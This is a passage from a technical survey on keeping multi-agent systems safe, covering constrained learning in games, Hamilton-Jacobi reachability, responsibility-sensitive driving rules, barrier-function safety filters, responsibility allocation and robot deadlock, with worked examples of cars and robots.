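Recursive feasibility usually assumes that the agents carry out the same joint plan. When the cars are 30 m apart, there is one equilibrium in which car 1 coasts and car 2 brakes, and another in which the roles are reversed. If each car follows the equilibrium in which it can coast, they are 10 m apart a second later and will crash, although both started from a feasible plan. If each car instead has to stop within its own 15 m, it can safely coast for half a second without knowing which equilibrium the other has chosen.

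## Keeping the constraint while agents are still learning

The planners above compute a joint plan before anyone moves. Agents that adjust their strategies while they act face a harder problem, because they carry out every intermediate strategy profile on the actual road or power line. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as performing well while satisfying the constraints both during and after training. A generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE) satisfies the constraints, but the most common method of reaching one violates them along the way.

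### Prices that rise after a violation

In the standard primal-dual update, the players take only one small step before the price changes again. In the sharing game, with step sizes s and t, the rule is

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - s\left(\nabla_{x_i} J_i + \lambda\right), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + t\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\right).$$

With s = 1/4, t = 1 and everything at zero to begin with, the first six rounds go as follows:

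| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.406 | 1.250 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.828 | 0.359 | 1.188 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.773 | 0.289 | 1.063 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.730 | 0.238 | 0.969 | 0.594 |

The players end up at the variational equilibrium, (3/4, 1/4) with a price of 1/2. Before that, they overload the line for four rounds, by as much as a quarter of its capacity, and again in rounds 10 to 13, by up to 0.016.

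Some overload is unavoidable here, because the price starts at zero, has to reach 1/2, and rises only when the line is overloaded. Starting at the correct price of 1/2 doesn't prevent it. The line then has spare capacity in the first round, so the price drops to zero, and by round 3 the total is again 1.25. A larger t makes the price react faster, but with these steps the process doesn't settle if t is 6 or more.

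Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated market game where four companies sell in three markets with limited capacity. The primal-dual method left the feasible set at the start and returned only gradually.

If the players don't act on the intermediate values, it may be enough for the constraint to hold by a deadline. *Prescribed-Time Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. The players reach the equilibrium at a time the user sets in advance, wherever they start, and the method enforces the constraints at that time. If the intermediate values are real loads or positions, the players need a different rule.

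### A barrier in front of the limit

Jordan and Kamgarpour give each player a reason to slow down before it reaches the limit. They write the constraints as $c_j(x) \ge \alpha_j$ and add a logarithmic term to every player's payoff:

$$B_i(x) = u_i(x) + \eta \sum_j \log\left(c_j(x) - \alpha_j\right).$$

The slack $c_j(x) - \alpha_j$ is the room left before constraint j is violated. As it shrinks to zero, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. All players move at the same time, each in the direction that raises its own $B_i$ fastest. In the sharing game, the extra term acts as a penalty on each extra unit of use, equal to η divided by the spare capacity, so it is already high when the line is nearly full.

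A barrier alone doesn't keep the players safe, because one step can take them past the limit. With η = 0.01 and a fixed step of 1/4, the players move from (0, 0) to about (0.50, 0.25), where a quarter of the line is free and the barrier adds a price of only 0.04. The next step takes them to (0.74, 0.36), which overloads the line by 0.10 and leaves the barrier's logarithm undefined.

The step size therefore has to shrink with the slack. Let β be the smallest slack over all constraints, m the number of players, b the number of constraints, and L a bound on how steep the payoffs and constraints are. The step γ is at most

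$$\frac{\beta^2}{2mL^2(\beta + \eta b)}.$$

The proof that every iterate stays feasible is short:

1. At slack β, the slope of $B_i$ is at most $L(\beta + \eta b)/\beta$, so no player moves further than γ times that.
2. A constraint changes by at most L times the distance moved. All m players together therefore change it by at most $\gamma m L^2(\beta + \eta b)/\beta$.
3. With γ as above, this is at most β/2. One round can use up half of the remaining slack but never all of it.

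A second bound on γ keeps the step short enough for the curvature of the barrier, so that the players also make progress. If each player in the sharing game can draw up to 1, L = 2 is a valid bound, and the two bounds on γ allow a step of about 0.06 at the start. Near the resting point, the step is about 80 times shorter.

If the steps keep shrinking, the players could stall near the limit. Jordan and Kamgarpour rule this out with an extra assumption, that near the boundary some joint move always restores slack at a minimum rate. The slack then never falls below a fixed multiple of η, but that multiple can be extremely small. With ten constraints, their formula gives less than $10^{-24}$ even in the best case, and the guaranteed step size shrinks with it. This is a worst-case bound, and a real run may do far better, but it guarantees little for the eight-car merge, which has 112 distance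 conditions per time step.

The players can all move at once without disturbing each other because their separate updates amount to climbing a single function. The barrier term is the same for every player, so if the original game has a potential function, adding the barrier to it gives a potential function for the new game. The method therefore works only for potential games.

Reaching accuracy ε, where no player can gain more than ε by a feasible change, takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds. Comparable methods without coupled constraints need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Making the answer ten times as accurate therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds instead of a hundred, because the steps near the boundary are short. The theorem guarantees only that some round within this number is accurate enough, not necessarily the last one.

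In the sharing game with η = 0.01, the players settle at about (0.740, 0.240), just short of the limit. The limit has the same implicit multiplier for both players, so this point is close to the variational equilibrium. Reducing η brings them closer to it.

The players must start strictly inside the feasible set. The hard limit in the crossing game, pq ≤ 0, has no such starting point, because a crash probability cannot be negative. The method can therefore handle a crash limit of 1 percent but not a limit of zero.

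Jordan and Kamgarpour ran two simulations. In the first, two players with a common payoff must keep the product of their efforts at or below 0.15, which makes the feasible set nonconvex. In the second, five players each send between 0 and 10 units of flow along their own path through a network. Each player's payoff is 42 per unit sent, reduced by congestion, and two of the links have capacities of 2.7 and 7. Starting from half a unit each, the players converged to an equilibrium without ever exceeding either capacity. The two-player game is the harder test of the theory because the routing limits are linear.

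Both simulations use exact slopes, and Jordan and Kamgarpour leave noisy feedback to future work. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) already handle noisy feedback for a single learner in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they use a log barrier to train a policy from human preferences. They estimate the slack cautiously and prove that, with high probability, every policy they run during training is feasible, including those run only to explore. Their proof does not have to account for other agents that are also learning, because their setting is not a game.

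### Prices that rise before the limit

Meng and colleagues keep the price of the primal-dual method but change how the players set it. Their players adjust continuously. In the sharing game, player i's amount changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = -\nabla_{x_i} J_i - \lambda_i.$$

Control engineers would read this as a system with state x and control input λ. They can then choose the input with a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state whose rate of change is restricted so that the system stays in the safe set. Write S for the total $x_1 + x_2$. The restriction is

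$$\dot{S} \le \alpha\,(1 - S).$$

The total may rise quickly while the line has plenty of room, more slowly as it fills, and not at all once it is full. A total that starts below the limit therefore never crosses it, which makes the feasible set forward invariant.

Suppose for simplicity that both players face one common price. Without it, the total would rise at the rate $3 - 2S$, and each unit of price slows it by 2. The lowest price that satisfies the restriction is

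$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{3 - 2S - \alpha(1 - S)}{2}\right).$$

With α = 4, the price is zero until the line is half full, and from then on it equals $S - \tfrac12$. It reaches the equilibrium price of 1/2 when the line is full. A smaller α makes the players slow down earlier. At α = 1, the price is already 1 when nobody is drawing anything.

In the full method, nobody computes a common price. Each player i has a share $h_i$ of the limit and sets its own price so that

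$$\dot{x}_i \le \alpha\,(h_i - x_i) + a_i,$$

where the adjustment $a_i$ depends on messages from its neighbours in a communication network. The adjustments always add up to zero, because what one player gains another gives up. Adding the inequalities for all players gives the restriction on the total, so the constraint holds even while the players' prices still differ. When the process comes to rest, the prices agree, and the profile is the exact variational equilibrium. Each player's price depends on its neighbours' current prices, however, so at every instant the players have to solve for all the prices together.

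The constraint holds for any positive α, but convergence needs more. The game must be strongly monotone:

$$\langle F(x) - F(y), x - y \rangle \ge \mu \|x - y\|^2 \quad \text{for some } \mu > 0,$$

where F is the list of the players' marginal costs. If F changes by at most θ per unit of distance, the players converge whenever $\alpha > \theta^2/(4\mu)$. Both constants are 2 in the sharing game, so α has to exceed 1/2. The proof tracks a weighted squared distance to the equilibrium, which includes the variables that the players exchange, and shows that it never grows.

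In the market game where the primal-dual method broke the capacity limits, the CBF method stayed within them throughout. Meng and colleagues also compared it with a log-barrier method whose barrier weakens over time, starting both at the equilibrium. The log-barrier method temporarily pushed the players away from the equilibrium, whereas the CBF method kept them there.

Two extensions bring the method closer to real systems. One lets players who see only their neighbours' decisions estimate the rest. Using estimates requires a larger α, but the increase is smaller if the network is densely and evenly connected. The other extension covers agents with momentum, which control their acceleration instead of their speed. The rule then applies the limit to a look-ahead value, which is the current amount plus its rate of change divided by a constant. In a simulated network with two links, four such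 users settled on their data rates without exceeding either link's capacity.

The theorem for agents with momentum assumes only a start within the limit, but its proof also requires the look-ahead value to start there. This extra condition matters because if the total is exactly at the limit and still rising, it will exceed the limit an instant later, whatever the players do.

The proofs cover affine constraints (linear ones with a constant added) and players who adjust continuously. Meng and colleagues list nonlinear constraints and discrete time as open problems. A minimum distance between two robots, for example, is not an affine constraint. The assumption of continuous time also matters. If players in the common-price version with α = 4 update only every half unit of time, the total rises from (0, 0), where the price is zero, at a rate of 3 and reaches 1.5 before any player can react.

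### One agent at a time

Two cars waiting at the crossing crash if both switch to going in the same round. Alatur and colleagues let one agent change its policy per round. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, is for Markov games with a potential function and a limit on expected cost:

1. The agents start from a joint policy that satisfies the limit.
2. Each agent works out its best policy within the limit, on the assumption that the others keep theirs.
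3. Only the agent with the largest gain switches.
4. The process stops when no agent would gain more than ε/2.

At the crossing, one car goes and the other then has no safe way to improve, so the process stops at (go, wait) or (wait, go).

Each switch by one agent raises the potential by more than ε/2. The potential is bounded, so the process ends after at most 2nH/ε rounds, where n is the number of agents, H is the number of steps in a run, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, that is at most 240 rounds. The result is an approximate equilibrium, but it may not be a good one.

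The algorithm works only if every intermediate policy is feasible. If agents could exceed the limit even slightly, they might get stuck at a policy that violates it and that no agent can fix alone, as when all three cars go. Finding a feasible starting policy can be hard in general, but with a single constraint, a small group of agents can find one by acting as a single decision-maker and minimizing the cost.

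Besides the 4-by-4 grid, Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm on a congestion game with eight agents, where the cost rose from 0 to near its limit of 0.5. As the paper describes the game, however, the cost is at most 1 and can arise only if the game starts in its unsafe state, which happens half the time. The expected cost therefore cannot exceed 0.5 whatever the agents do, so this experiment is a weak test of safety.

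So far the agents know how their actions change the state. If they have to learn this, the number of samples they need depends on how they may collect them. With a simulator that can be queried at any state and action, the number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{H^8}{\varepsilon^3 \zeta^2},$$

apart from logarithms and factors for the numbers of agents, states and actions. Here ζ is the margin by which every agent can bring the cost below the limit, whatever the others do. If the agents can learn only by acting and have to respect the limit throughout, the number grows in proportion to

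$$\frac{H^{10}}{\varepsilon^5 c^2},$$

where c, which is at most ζ, is the margin of a safe policy that each agent must be able to fall back on in every round. Halving ε multiplies the first number by 8 and the second by 32. Both guarantees hold with high probability.

"Safe exploration" here means limiting the expected number of collisions, so agents can still collide while learning. With two agents, six steps, ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the algorithm runs a single joint policy about 1.4 million times to measure its rewards. A limit of 0.1 expected collisions per run therefore allows about 140,000 expected collisions over those runs. The learning version cannot enforce a limit of 0 because it needs a safety margin. The version for known games can enforce that limit if the agents start from a policy that never causes a collision.

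Agents could also learn simultaneously in such games. Jordan and Kamgarpour mention an earlier algorithm from 2024 in which agents do this independently, but the policies it produces during learning may break the constraint.

### Bounding the total violation

A weaker guarantee is that violations stay small in total. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives one for a two-player game in which one player tries to minimize a reward, the other tries to maximize it, and their combined resource use may not exceed a budget. The players do not know how their actions change their states. Over T episodes, they use a primal-dual update whose dual variable adds up all past violations.

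Ding and colleagues measure performance by regret, the players' total loss compared with playing the constrained equilibrium chosen in hindsight. Over $T$ episodes, regret and total constraint violation both grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many episodes, the total violation may be ten times as large, but the average violation per episode falls to a tenth.

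They define the total violation as

$$\left[\sum_{t} (\text{use in episode } t - \text{budget})\right]_+,$$

where the bracket replaces a negative sum by zero. As with a limit on expected cost, an episode with low use can therefore cancel one with high use. In the trace of the sharing game, the excesses in rounds 2 to 5 add up to 0.625, but the measure after five rounds is only 0.375, because round 1 left a quarter of the line unused.

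This suits a budget, which the constraint models, but not an overheating cable. The constraint also can't describe a collision, because it adds a quantity that depends only on one player to one that depends only on the other.

In return, the players don't have to start from a policy that satisfies the budget with room to spare, although one must exist. The rewards may also change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The constraints may vary only at random around a fixed average, because an earlier result shows that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation low when constraints change arbitrarily.

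### Would self-interested agents follow the rule?

Every guarantee in this section assumes that all players run the prescribed rule. A single owner can ensure this by installing the same software across its fleet. Independent agents could often do better by departing from the rule, and the effect on the constraint then depends on the method.

With the log barrier, a player can gain by using a smaller η than the others. In the sharing game, suppose player 2 uses 0.01 and player 1 uses a third of that. Player 1 then faces a third of player 2's price, and they settle at about (0.872, 0.115) instead of (0.740, 0.240). Player 1's cost drops from 0.067 to 0.016. If player 1 ignores the barrier and moves in small steps, player 2 drops to zero and player 1 gets its ideal amount. The line stays safe because player 2 responds to the measured load, but player 2, who follows the rule, has to make the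 whole reduction.

The CBF method is less robust to a player that ignores the limit. Suppose each player has a share of 1/2 and starts at zero with α = 4, but player 1 ignores the limit and reports a price of zero. Player 2's rule lets its draw rise to 1/2, which is both its share and its ideal amount, while player 1's draw rises to 1, for a total of 1.5. Player 2 follows the rule throughout, but the rule depends only on player 2's own draw and the messages it receives, not on the total load.

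Turn-taking gives agents a reason to exaggerate, since the agent that reports the largest gain gets to switch. At the crossing, a car that reports a gain of 4 instead of 3 goes first and earns 3, and the honest car gets 1. The false report lowers the honest car's payoff but doesn't cause a crash, while a car that switches out of turn can cause one.

Either player can cause a violation, so Ding and colleagues' method has to specify who bears the burden of preventing one. They assume that the two players compete for the reward but work together to satisfy the constraint, and so share that burden. A player in a zero-sum game, however, would rather leave it to its opponent.

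The choice of a safe starting point can also limit which equilibria the players can reach. The log-barrier method keeps the whole path between consecutive iterates feasible, so the players cannot leave the connected piece of the feasible set in which they begin. If the set consists of two separate bands, each with its own equilibrium, whoever chooses the starting point also chooses the band. Agents with different interests would have to agree on the band before they start learning.

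Observing the constraint is a weaker requirement. A meter can show the load on a line, and cars can measure the gap between them. Players using the log-barrier method don't need to exchange messages, although they must agree on constants such as L to use the same step size. But each player also needs a noise-free measurement of how fast each constraint changes with that player's action, which a meter does not show.

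The restrictions on the game itself exclude some of the simplest conflicts. The game in which one player minimizes xy and the other maximizes it has no potential function and is monotone but not strongly monotone, so none of the three methods that keep the constraint throughout has a convergence guarantee for it, even if both players follow the rule exactly.

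## Worst-case analysis and safety filters

The methods so far all require the other agents to play their part in an equilibrium, follow a mediator, or run a prescribed update rule. Worst-case analysis drops these requirements and looks for the states from which one agent can stay safe against any actions physically available to the others.

### Reachability as a zero-sum game

The best-known form of worst-case analysis is Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a two-player game. The controller tries to keep the system out of an unsafe set, and the adversary, which can represent another vehicle or the wind, tries to push it in. The game is zero-sum by construction, whatever the real objective of the other vehicle's driver.

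As before, h(x) measures the safety margin in state x, such as the gap between two cars. With controller input u, adversary input w and time τ left to play, the value of the game is

$$V(\tau, x) = \sup_u \inf_w \min_{0 \le s \le \tau} h(x(s)).$$

The safety value is the smallest margin when both sides play perfectly. If it is positive, the controller can guarantee safety. The adversary may react to the controller's current input, which gives the adversary a slight advantage and makes the guarantee conservative. Li and Azizan use a similar safety value, but theirs assumes that all agents follow one joint policy.

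The value function solves an equation, which Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write as

$$\max\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - H,\; V - h\right\} = 0, \qquad H = \max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x, u, w),$$

where f is the rate at which the state changes. The value never exceeds the current margin h. Where it is below h, it changes at the rate that results when both sides choose their best input at that instant.

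Two cars in a lane give a case that we can solve by hand. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the rear car at up to 6 m/s², and the rear car reacts instantly. The state consists of the gap d and the two speeds, $v_f$ and $v_r$. The front car does the most harm by braking fully, and the rear car's best reply is to brake fully too. They stop after $v_f^2/16$ and $v_r^2/12$ metres, so if the game lasts long enough,

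$$V = \min\left(d,\; d + \frac{v_f^2}{16} - \frac{v_r^2}{12}\right).$$

Where the second expression is smaller, the partial derivatives of V with respect to d, $v_f$ and $v_r$ are 1, $v_f/8$ and $-v_r/6$. Hence $H = (v_f - v_r) - v_f + v_r = 0$, as the equation requires when V no longer depends on the time left. When both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car needs a gap of more than 8.3 m.

### Why the computation grows so fast

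Few games have such a formula. Standard solvers compute V at every point on a grid over the state space, so each additional state variable multiplies the work. Givens and colleagues describe an encounter between two aircraft with three numbers, which give their relative position and heading. A grid with 81 values of each number has 531,441 points. Describing each aircraft by its own position and heading takes six numbers and about 280 billion points. Adding a third aircraft brings the total to about 150 quadrillion points, which would take more than an exabyte to store.

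Bansal and colleagues list several ways around this. Some systems split into subsystems that a computer can solve separately. Vehicles can also plan in a strict order of priority, each treating those above it as moving obstacles. For three vehicles, one method combines the solutions for each pair through a further optimization, with a proof that none of the vehicles collide.

Garg and colleagues concluded in 2023 that HJ methods cannot handle the joint state of a team because of their dependence on dimension. Neural networks have since let these methods handle more dimensions by learning V from sampled states instead of storing it on a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. The paper's filter, running in real time, also kept a small physical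 race car from colliding.

Using a learned V gives up the safety guarantee, because a V that is slightly too high classifies some unsafe states as safe. Givens and colleagues found that earlier networks overestimated V in about half of the states of an aircraft encounter described by six numbers. They changed the training so that most errors were cautious underestimates, and the learned values were then at or below the true values in 99 percent of states.

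Each learned value function was also used as a safety filter that took over the steering whenever the function's value fell to zero or below. In one set of tests with two aircraft, every run began in a state from which the true value function could guarantee safety. Against an adversary trained to cause collisions, aircraft using the learned filter still collided in 7.8 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent without a filter. When the same kind of encounter was described with three numbers, the rates were 0.4 percent with the filter and 21.5 percent without it. With three cooperating vehicles, the filter cut collisions from 15.5 to 4.2 percent, but nobody can compute the true values for that case, so some runs may have started in states where a collision was already unavoidable.

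Statistical checks recover part of the safety guarantee. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) first certify a deliberately small safe set to a chosen probability, then enlarge it locally while a simulated racing drone flies. The result is still a probability bound, which is a soft constraint.

### What the worst case costs

The size of the safe set depends heavily on the actions available to the other agents in the analysis. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s, and the rear car holds its speed for 0.5 s before braking at 6 m/s². It travels 10 m before it reacts and 33.3 m while it brakes. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop in 25 m, so the rear car needs a gap of 18.3 m.

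If the front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s², it takes longer to stop than the rear car, and the gap is smallest while both are still moving. The rear car comes 0.5 m closer during its reaction time and is then 2 m/s faster. It loses this difference at a net 2 m/s², closing another 1 m, for a total of 1.5 m.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Gap needed | Cars per lane and hour |
|---|---|---|
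| 4 m/s² | 1.5 m | 12,000 |
| 8 m/s² | 18.3 m | 3,150 |
| Instant stop | 43.3 m | 1,500 |

The last column assumes that cars are 4.5 m long and all keep exactly this gap. If the optimistic row's assumption is wrong and the front car does brake at 8 m/s², a car following 1.5 m behind hits it about 0.6 s later.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that full worst-case safety is impossible on a road because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from driving into it. It can avoid such positions only by staying off the road. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), assumes a *reasonable* worst case, which includes a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake. A car that keeps the RSS distance and brakes as prescribed never hits the car ahead if that car stays within the limit. They want regulators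 to set the limit because it determines what every driver may assume about the others.

On the single-lane road from earlier, no gap is safe against an oncoming car that never brakes, so RSS makes both drivers responsible for braking. If two cars approach each other at 10 m/s each, hold that speed for a 0.5 s reaction time, and then brake at 5 m/s², they need a gap of 30 m to stop without colliding. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that RSS distances are safe, both for cars that follow each other and for cars that meet head-on.

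Pedestrians make the problem worse because they can change direction at once. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s can reach any point within 1.4 m in one second, an area of about 6 square metres. In a crowd of one person per square metre, about six people could therefore reach any given spot in that time. A robot that moves only where nobody could be will not move, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. According to *L2B* (2020), above a certain level of congestion the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or takes needless detours.

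Better forecasts alone do not stop a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work arguing that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path, because a planner that treats those paths as fixed does not account for people making room. *Frozone* (2020) steers the robot away from areas where pedestrians are likely to block it. It is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and it considers freezing hard to avoid completely in denser crowds unless people cooperate. It is hard to tell how far later systems have moved this limit because, according to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), many demonstrations do not report controlled crowd densities or test the robot in denser crowds than it was trained for.

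### The runtime filter

A safety filter lets an agent use any planner it likes and corrects only the unsafe actions. The usual version relies on a control barrier function (CBF), which some learning rules also use to keep their intermediate choices safe. Here it acts on physical motion. If h is the barrier and $u_{\text{des}}$ the action that the planner wants, the filter solves

$$\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

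over the actions that the motors and brakes can deliver. The margin h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. For most vehicle models, the condition is linear in u, so the filter is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve many times per second.

The worst-case value function V can serve as the barrier, as it does for pairs of agents in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025). The gap alone is inadequate because it ignores braking distance, which V includes. In the two-car example, full braking keeps V from falling whatever the front car does, so the filter has an action to choose as long as V is positive.

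Now let two robots drive towards each other in a corridor at speeds $s_1$ and $s_2$, which they control directly. Let r be the distance between them beyond the required minimum. With α = 1 per second, the condition is

$$s_1 + s_2 \le r.$$

Suppose r is 1 m and the planners output speeds of 1 m/s and 0.5 m/s. This is the same as the sharing game, with closing speed in place of power. A central filter minimizes the sum of the two squared corrections and returns 0.75 m/s and 0.25 m/s, which is the variational equilibrium.

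### Splitting the condition into shares

The robots can enforce the condition without a central computer by dividing it between them. Robot 1 satisfies $s_1 \le \theta r$ and robot 2 satisfies $s_2 \le (1-\theta) r$. These inequalities add up to the original one, so the robots never come too close if both satisfy their own. The share θ also determines which robot gives way. Equal shares give both robots a speed of 0.5, while θ = 3/4 gives robot 1 a speed of 0.75 and robot 2 a speed of 0.25. Each value of θ from 1/2 to 1 selects a different generalized Nash equilibrium of the sharing game.

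The guarantee fails as soon as one robot exceeds its share. Suppose θ is 1/2 and robot 2 drives at 1.5 m/s without a filter. Robot 1 slows down as its share requires, but the two still get closer than the minimum distance after about 0.6 s. Robot 1 could prevent this by satisfying the whole condition itself. It would measure robot 2's speed, find that its own limit is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 m/s, and back away. This works only if it can reverse fast enough and has room behind it. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) treats pursuers as worst-case opponents in the barrier condition for aircraft that are being chased.

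Equal shares are a poor choice when agents differ in capability. Suppose a truck that can brake at 2 m/s² and a car that can brake at 8 m/s² meet head-on, and the safety filter requires 8 m/s² of combined braking. An equal split assigns 4 m/s² to the truck, which it cannot deliver, although the car could do all the braking alone. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) measures how hard each robot can accelerate along the line between them and moves any infeasible share into the range that both can manage. In this example, the truck's share must be between 0 and 2 m/s².

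In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) choose the shares that leave the most constrained agent as much reserve as possible. In the example, the truck brakes at 1 m/s² and the car at 7 m/s², so each has 1 m/s² left. Splitting the braking in proportion to braking power would assign them 1.6 and 6.4 m/s² and leave the truck only 0.4 m/s². In 320 paired simulations, Sah and Keshavan's allocation reduced how often at least one filter had no solution from about 50 percent of control steps to 6.2 percent. Runs with a safety violation fell from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160, or 15 percent.

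*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) assigns each conflict to the agents best placed to resolve it, to keep the team's total effort low. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) lets the agents settle the assignment by auction and reports safe interactions in simulations with different numbers of agents. Both methods suit cooperative teams. In traffic among strangers, a robot first has to estimate how much the others will contribute, and if it relies on that estimate, it is safe only when the estimate is right. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) learns a probability distribution over each agent's share of responsibility instead of a single number.

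### When no safe action is left

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) describes how barrier conditions can conflict when robots are crowded together. Garg and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2023, especially when motors and brakes have limits.

Consider three cars in a lane. The gap ahead requires the middle car to brake at 3 m/s² or more. The gap behind has a share too, which forbids it to brake at more than 1 m/s². The car can meet either demand, but not both. In terms of its acceleration u, they are

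$$-u - 3 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad u + 1 \ge 0.$$

Adding them eliminates u and leaves −2 ≥ 0, which is false. Sah and Keshavan turn this argument into an exact test. They look for weights on the constraints, adding up to 1, under which the combined demand exceeds what the agents can deliver. If no such weights exist, the filter has a solution. In the example, weights of one half give a reserve of −1. Stronger brakes would not help because u has dropped out, but a different split of responsibility would. In 94 percent of the 52 failures they examined, the test identified an interaction whose relaxation made the filter solvable again.

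RSS avoids this conflict by making only the rear car responsible for each gap. Every demand on a car is then an upper limit on its acceleration, and obeying the strictest one satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the scheme would fail if the front car also had to speed up when another car approached from behind.

A group of agents can be unsafe even when each pair is safe on its own. Suppose robot B is in a corridor and can move at 1.5 m/s, while robots A and C approach from opposite ends at 1 m/s. B can outrun either one indefinitely, so the pairs A-B and B-C both pass a worst-case analysis. But if A and C each start 10 m from B and don't stop, they trap it within 10 seconds.

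Engineers still build filters from pairwise conditions because, as *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) explains, it is hard to find a single barrier function for a whole fleet. Each vessel in that paper must choose an action that satisfies all its pairwise conditions, but the construction alone does not guarantee that such an action exists. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the team can lose safety only after some agent's conditions have become impossible to satisfy together. Monitoring for such conflicts would therefore give warning before a violation, though not necessarily in time to prevent it.

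A filter can also allow a small, penalized violation of the condition so that it always returns an answer. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) do this for robots that cross a shared zone. They prove a bound on the violation and enlarge the safety margin to absorb it. Raising the penalty does not remove the part of the violation that comes from the limit on braking.

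### Safe but stuck

The two robots in the corridor can also deadlock. Their speeds fall with the distance that remains, so they stop face to face at the minimum distance and never reach their goals, even though the filter works as intended. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) shows that the same thing can happen in open space when two robots drive straight at each other, because the filter removes the forward motion and the planner's command includes no sideways motion. A small push can free them, but they may get stuck again. The paper also presents a controller that provably gets the robots out of the deadlock.

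Garg and colleagues named combining safety with guaranteed progress as another open problem. Some later methods detect deadlock as it develops. In *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025), each agent switches its deadlock resolution on or off based on a risk measure derived from the barrier.

Rostomyan and colleagues rule out deadlock in advance. Their robots follow fixed straight corridors through one conflict zone, and at most one robot may be inside at a time, which extends the crossing game's rule to any number of robots. The filter's objective contains an extra term that makes some robots slow down for others before the safety condition becomes active. A table of numbers in this term, the yielding matrix, specifies which robot of each pair tends to yield, though a robot that usually yields can still go first if it is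 well ahead. They prove that, under certain conditions on the matrix and the planners, the robots cannot all stop before the zone. The proof assumes a central computer that knows every robot's state and controls every robot, so it does not apply to cars from different owners.

### What a filter does to the game

A filter changes the actions that are available, and the other players can take this into account. Suppose both cars in the crossing game have a filter that stops them if both try to go. A double attempt then costs nothing but time:

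| | Car 2 tries to go | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 tries to go** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Car 1 waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is the original game with a crash penalty of zero. The two pure equilibria remain. In the mixed equilibrium, each car now tries to go 75 percent of the time, up from 25 percent at L = 8, and its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.75. There are no crashes, but neither car crosses in 62.5 percent of encounters.

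The extra boldness matters if the filter is imperfect. When L = 96, the unfiltered cars crash in 0.09 percent of encounters. If the filter fails in one of every hundred double attempts, the expected penalty for a double attempt drops to 0.96, so each car tries to go about 60 percent of the time. The cars then crash in 0.37 percent of encounters, about four times as often as without the filter. If the filter fails only once in a thousand double attempts, crashes become rarer than without it, at about 0.05 percent. Both results assume that the cars know about the filter and play the mixed equilibrium, which is unstable.

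Now suppose that only car 2 has a filter, and it always stops when car 1 goes. Car 1 gets 3 by going, whatever car 2 would otherwise do, and at most 1 by waiting. There is no longer an equilibrium in which car 1 yields, so car 2 always gets 1. Its owner would do better if car 1 believed the filter was off. Drivers may be able to exploit RSS in the same way, because one of its rules requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another, even if someone else is at fault. A driver who knows this can push in and expect the RSS car to brake.

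There is little direct evidence that people or rival software exploit such filters. In racing simulations by Pustilnik and colleagues, the faster car overtook more often when it took less responsibility for avoiding a collision. This suggests that such exploitation could occur, but neither car had a filter that guaranteed it would yield. The adversaries in the reachability tests try to cause collisions rather than to get ahead of a car that is known to give way.

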